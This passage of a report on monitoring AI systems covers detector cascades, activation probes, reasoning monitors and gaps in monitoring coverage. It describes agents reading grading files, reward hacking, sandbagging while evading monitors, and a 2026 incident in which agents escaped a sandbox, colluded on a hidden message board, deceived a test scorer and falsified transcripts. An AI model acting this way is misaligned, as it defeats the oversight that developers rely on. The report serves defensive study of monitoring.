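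Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On Commit0, ranking actions by how common they were within the group worked just as well, because 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions were misbehaviour. A reviewer reading actions at random would have come across a case after about six. The main benefit on Commit0 may have been that showing similar actions together let a reviewer see a habit of copying in commands that look innocent individually. The experiment didn't measure this, because it counted a case as found once it reached the reviewer, whether or not she would have recognised it.

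The figures also apply only if the reviewer already knows which group to examine. Commit0 had 15 models, so a reviewer who didn't know would read up to 15 actions, the top one for each model, before finding the problem, which is still very little work.

Adding examples found this way to a judge's instructions has had mixed results. Six examples of cheating raised the AUROC of a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, from 0.62 to 0.68. With the same examples, GPT-5.4 mini with extended reasoning caught 58% of cheating at a 5% false-positive rate, down from 86%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger judge focus too narrowly on particular tricks. Operators should therefore test new instructions on labelled cases before using them.

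### Faults that groups have in common

A comparison between groups finds only what differs between them. If all 15 models had copied from the project history equally often, the Commit0 map would have shown nothing unusual. Models trained on similar data or by similar methods may well share a fault, and an operator who compares each new version with the last will miss anything that both versions do. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the method can still rank actions without a comparison, though sometimes much less efficiently.

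As with other anomalies, most differences between groups are harmless. This month's log may differ from last month's mainly because users have started preparing for exams. Giving both groups the same tasks removes differences caused by changes in what users ask for, but this is rarely possible with logs of ordinary use.

The way actions are summarised creates further gaps. The model that writes Hodoscope's summaries is instructed to leave out file names so that similar actions in different projects match. As a result, reading an ordinary source file and reading a file of test answers could produce the same description. The original text stays attached to each point on the map, but a reviewer will open it only if something draws her attention to that point. Each description also covers only one action. If an agent reads a customer list and emails it to someone 20 steps later, the map may show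 two ordinary actions.

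## Screening and monitoring in live systems

Studies of recorded use can take weeks, but a live service has to screen each output while the user waits. If the screening model is a language model as large as the one it checks, the service may cost twice as much to run. Operators therefore try to spend very little on screening most traffic and more on the small part that looks suspicious.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

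In a cascade, a cheap detector checks every output, and a more accurate but more expensive one checks only what the first detector flags. In the simplest version, the system blocks an output only if both detectors flag it. Let s₁ and f₁ be the first detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and let s₂ and f₂ be the second detector's rates on the outputs that reach it. Then

combined sensitivity = s₁·s₂

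combined false-positive rate = f₁·f₂.

Suppose the first detector screens every output with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and the second checks only what the first flags, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, together they catch 85.5% of bad outputs, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If a service produces ten million outputs a day and 100 are bad, the first detector passes on about 500,000. The second flags about 5,000 harmless outputs and 86 bad ones, so about one flag in 60 is correct. If the first detector costs a hundredth as much per output as the second, the cascade costs about 6% as much as running the second on everything.

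The second detector's rates have to be measured on outputs that the first one flagged, because these are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Suppose the first detector flags 5% of all harmless outputs, and the second would flag 0.1% of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, the cascade would have a false-positive rate of 5% × 0.1% = 0.005%. But if both detectors tend to make mistakes on the same outputs, the first may flag every harmless output that the second would flag, and the cascade's false-positive rate would then be 0.1%.

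A cascade can't catch anything that its first detector misses, so operators set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms there. A false alarm that the second detector clears uses only some computing time.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to detect exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. That is only 19 conversations, so the increase across all traffic could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the amount of computation required by 23%.

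That system checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the older system.

They then built a cascade. A smaller language model, which uses about a third as much compute as the main classifier, checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the main classifier. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. The small model accounted for 77% of that, so the obvious next step was a first check that used less compute.

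The final system uses a linear probe as its first check. For each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

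The software averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. If the average exceeds a threshold, the main classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two detectors' scores. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring traffic without acting on the result. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

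| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade starting with a small model | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

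The new system uses much less compute than the older one. If the older system still added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests. The final system also refuses slightly more often than either of the two intermediate ones.

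If a system refuses 0.05% of requests, its false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, even if every refusal is a mistake, so nobody has to label the refusals to establish this limit. But the mistakes may fall mostly on a few users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If 1% of traffic were about biology and all the refusals fell there, one biology request in 20 would be refused.

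The refusal rate doesn't show how many harmful exchanges got through, so the evidence on sensitivity comes from red-teamers. An attack counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 such attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of uncovering at most one. The new system's lower count could therefore be luck. Attempts are also not independent, because people learn from their failures.

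No attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions. No attack in the paid red-teaming programme did so against the earlier cascade either, but experts working outside the programme later succeeded with a lot of effort and automated tools. A good result against one group of attackers is therefore limited evidence of how a system will perform against another.

### Probes for Gemini

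*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets and cover only prompts, so they do not show how many alarms the probes raise in practice or how many of those alarms are correct.

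Long prompts were the hardest to check because, as with long agent runs, averaging the scores hides a brief fault, while taking the highest score raises more false alarms. A simple probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in long prompts. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

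The researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to judge each prompt.

| Test set | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
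| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless coding prompts. This rate is too high for blocking prompts automatically but could be acceptable for choosing which ones to send to a better detector. Cyberattacks are hard to screen for because requests from attackers can closely resemble those from people who defend computers or write ordinary software.

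In Google DeepMind's cascade, the probe alone classifies prompts it scores very low or very high, and Gemini classifies the rest. If 60% of attacks score above the upper threshold, 30% fall between the two thresholds, and Gemini catches 90% of that middle group, the combined sensitivity is 60% + 27% = 87%. Because a high probe score is enough to flag a prompt, this cascade can catch attacks that Gemini would have missed, which a cascade that requires two flags cannot do.

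A cascade that passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either detector alone. The researchers also report a cascade that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, probably in a different setting, since passing on 8% of equally long prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them. The error measure weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and most of the error bars overlap. The evidence that a cascade saves money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

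### Alarms about agents

Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis software, has published a rare count of how many alarms about agents were right. Its detector reads an agent's trajectory and looks for people using the agent for cyberattacks or other unauthorised work. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's own internal data:

- 21 were confirmed detections;
- 2 were possible detections;
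- 26 needed more context;
- 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved case was real. Most of the false alarms came from work that looked like an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing a system's defences. Snowflake found that the technique an agent used and the model's confidence were no substitute for knowing who had asked for the work and whether that person was allowed to request it.

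These figures come from the vendor, Snowflake, which says they do not measure accuracy in production. Snowflake does not give the total number of sessions that the detector examined. The false-positive rate would be about 6% if there were 10,000 sessions and about 0.06% if there were a million. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it cannot show how many bad sessions the detector missed.

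In its plans for the next version, Snowflake also quotes an accuracy of 98.2% for faster models. But if fewer than 1.8% of sessions are bad, a detector that never raises an alarm is more accurate than that.

The design usefully counts lost inputs and unreadable answers from the judging model as detector failures. If the software counted them as harmless sessions, a broken monitor would make harmful activity look rare.

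OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says OpenAI reported that this monitoring covered more than 99.9% of traffic and worked better than relying on employee reports. The comparison with employees is encouraging, but employees may notice only a small share of faults. The coverage figure also doesn't measure how much misbehaviour is detected, because a monitor can read a trajectory without recognising what is wrong with it.

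### What a monitor can record

A monitor can examine an agent's messages and tool calls, the reasoning text it writes before acting, the model's activations, or the system calls made by the agent's programs. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer.

| Record | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool calls | What the agent asked for and what came back | What a program did once the agent had started it |
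| Reasoning text | Plans and reasons that the model writes down | Influences that the model doesn't write down |
| Activations | Internal patterns linked to a subject or kind of behaviour | Faults that the probe has not learned to detect |
| System calls | Programs started, files opened and computers contacted | The meaning of the text and the reason for an action |

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trajectory can omit much of what an agent's code does. In one run, an agent checked a bibliography with a short piece of code. The trajectory recorded one action, but the system calls showed 35 connections to a publication database. A harmful script could likewise read private files and send them elsewhere, and the trajectory might record only that the agent ran the script.

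The researchers ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and selected the 88 combinations of model and task in which all three runs passed the tests. Two reviewers read summaries of the recorded system calls. In 16 of the 88 combinations, they found activity unrelated to the task, which a test that checks only the final answer would miss. In six of those 16, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

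To test AgentSpy's security alerts, the researchers gave an agent tasks with harmful instructions hidden in the supporting files. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them. In the other four, the agent changed a project's settings inside the folder where it was allowed to work, so it broke none of the rules, which cover actions such as reading private keys or contacting unapproved computers.

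AgentSpy raised no alerts in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below about 9%. A busy office with many kinds of legitimate work would be a much harder test. The researchers also found no significant slowdown, but they timed each task only ten times with monitoring and ten without, which is enough to detect only large effects.

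System calls are of little use for detecting harmful text. A chatbot that states the wrong drug dose may make the same system calls as one that states the right dose. But the operating system records the calls, so an agent can't falsify the record simply by misreporting its actions. The record is therefore a good check on a trajectory, especially for agents that run programs.

### Reading the model's reasoning

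Many models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering or acting. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to read another's reasoning on programming tasks and look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring of its work. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, and that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one, o3-mini.

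Reading a model's reasoning should help a monitor catch misbehaviour that takes planning. An edit to a test file may look like ordinary maintenance, but the model may write in its reasoning that it is changing the test because it can't make the program work. Charnock and colleagues cite a later experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which access to reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour caught from 52% to 80%.

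Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the model continuing to write down what matters. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be much more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but cautions that the advantage may be fragile. Baker and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to hide what it is doing. Charnock and colleagues report that an error at Anthropic caused rewards to depend partly on the reasoning text in 8% of training episodes, which could have accidentally encouraged such hiding.

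A model's reasoning text can also omit something that influenced its answer, even when nobody trained the model to hide it. Earlier research had found such omissions mainly on questions that a model could answer without reasoning, where it might have in effect settled on an answer first and then written a justification. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested questions where this explanation does not apply because the reasoning was necessary, meaning that the model would give the answer less than 1% of the time without it.

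They measured how much one fact in the question, such as a patient's sex, affected the answer. Let p₁ be the chance that the model gives a particular answer when the question includes the fact, and p₀ the chance when it doesn't. If p₁ is larger, the fact must have influenced at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of those answers, assuming that the model would reach the answer without the fact's help no more often than p₀. For example, if p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 40%, the fact influenced at least 20% of the answers. If the reasoning mentions that influence in only 2% of them, a monitor reading it will miss at least nine tenths of the cases.

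On a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. Both influences were almost always missing from the reasoning. The experiments covered four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so larger models may behave differently.

The result matters most when someone wants to know why a model gave an answer, for example to check whether a hiring assistant is biased. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would miss an agent planning a theft over many steps. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be easier to monitor when the behaviour requires many consecutive steps of thought, but they have not yet tested this. The measure also assumes that reasoning should mention any influence with a noticeable effect, although even a doctor explaining a diagnosis may leave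 out routine facts.

More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought and at controlling what it writes in one. When instructed to, Astra could also deliberately underperform on tests while evading monitors designed to detect this. An operator who relies on reasoning text therefore needs to test whether monitoring still works for each new model.

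### Activity that nobody monitors

Even an excellent monitor can't detect faults in traffic it never receives. Charnock and colleagues say that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. OpenAI reports that less than 0.1% is unmonitored, but that figure applies to only one category of activity.

In March 2026, one METR employee with access to Anthropic's systems spent three weeks testing some of the company's monitoring of its internal agents. The monitoring covered agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not other traffic. It also missed all calls to subagents, helpers that an agent gives part of its work. METR found that changing one setting could make the software misclassify traffic, which would then be much less likely to be monitored. An outsider who could only send questions to the model would have had little chance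 of finding this.

A fault can also go unaddressed after a monitor detects it. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its misbehaving runs and keeps complete records of 90% of those. Its detector flags 80% of the recorded cases, later filters keep 90% of the flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of the cases they see. The company then responds to only about 52% of its misbehaving runs, even though every stage passes on at least 80% of the cases it receives.

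Companies seldom publish figures for every stage of their monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of training reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks. But Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated the stages in which software summarises cases and people review them. It also said it occasionally changed filters without measuring how many real cases the new ones would discard. An operator could test the whole process by planting harmless examples of misbehaviour and recording how many reach a reviewer and how soon. The delay matters because much monitoring of internal agents happens after they have acted.

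### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, although it allows some to delegate work and communicate. But about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary of the outside investigation (2026). They shared ways of cheating on the test and worked together for days to deceive the software that scored it.

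The incident was mainly a failure of coverage. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitors of reasoning text did not run on the tests involved. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be right, but the company responsible made this claim afterwards, and those safeguards did not prevent the break-in.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their restricted environment. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the test continued. Better detection would have helped only if someone had been ready to stop the test in response to an alert.

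The incident also shows why watching agents one at a time may not be enough. A single agent that reads a note and tries a suggestion may look normal, and the plan may become clear only when someone reads many agents' messages together. The monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running, so nobody knows how many of the 1,200 agents they would have flagged individually.

Comparing scores across agents can reveal a shared plan that screening each run separately would mostly miss. Suppose normal runs have a mean suspicion score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that taking part in the plan raises a run's score by only 0.2. A threshold that flags 1% of normal runs would flag just 1.7% of the participating ones. But the average of 1,200 independent normal runs has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an increase of 0.2 in that average would be almost impossible to miss. A new kind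 of task could also shift the average, so someone would still have to investigate the cause.

Monitors can also look for links between runs. If agents are supposed to be isolated from each other, software can list every outside address and shared file that each one uses, then flag any that unexpectedly appear in several runs. This doesn't require judging whether an individual message is suspicious. Clio similarly found coordinated accounts even though no single request broke the rules. But where agents are allowed to communicate, links are normal, so a monitor also has to assess what the agents are doing together.

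Reconstructing such an incident afterwards is slow and expensive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues estimate that the material comprised roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and that using AI to help analyse it cost about $400,000. The AI agents that did much of the analysis were often unreliable.

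An estimated 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because environments had restarted or runs had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and results differ from what had happened. A monitor reading those transcripts would have been judging a false record, however good it was at recognising misbehaviour. Records of system calls kept outside the agents' control could have exposed some of the differences.

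OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. This should close much of the gap in coverage. OpenAI will probably also need to compare runs with one another to detect another coordinated effort, and to give someone the authority to stop runs quickly.
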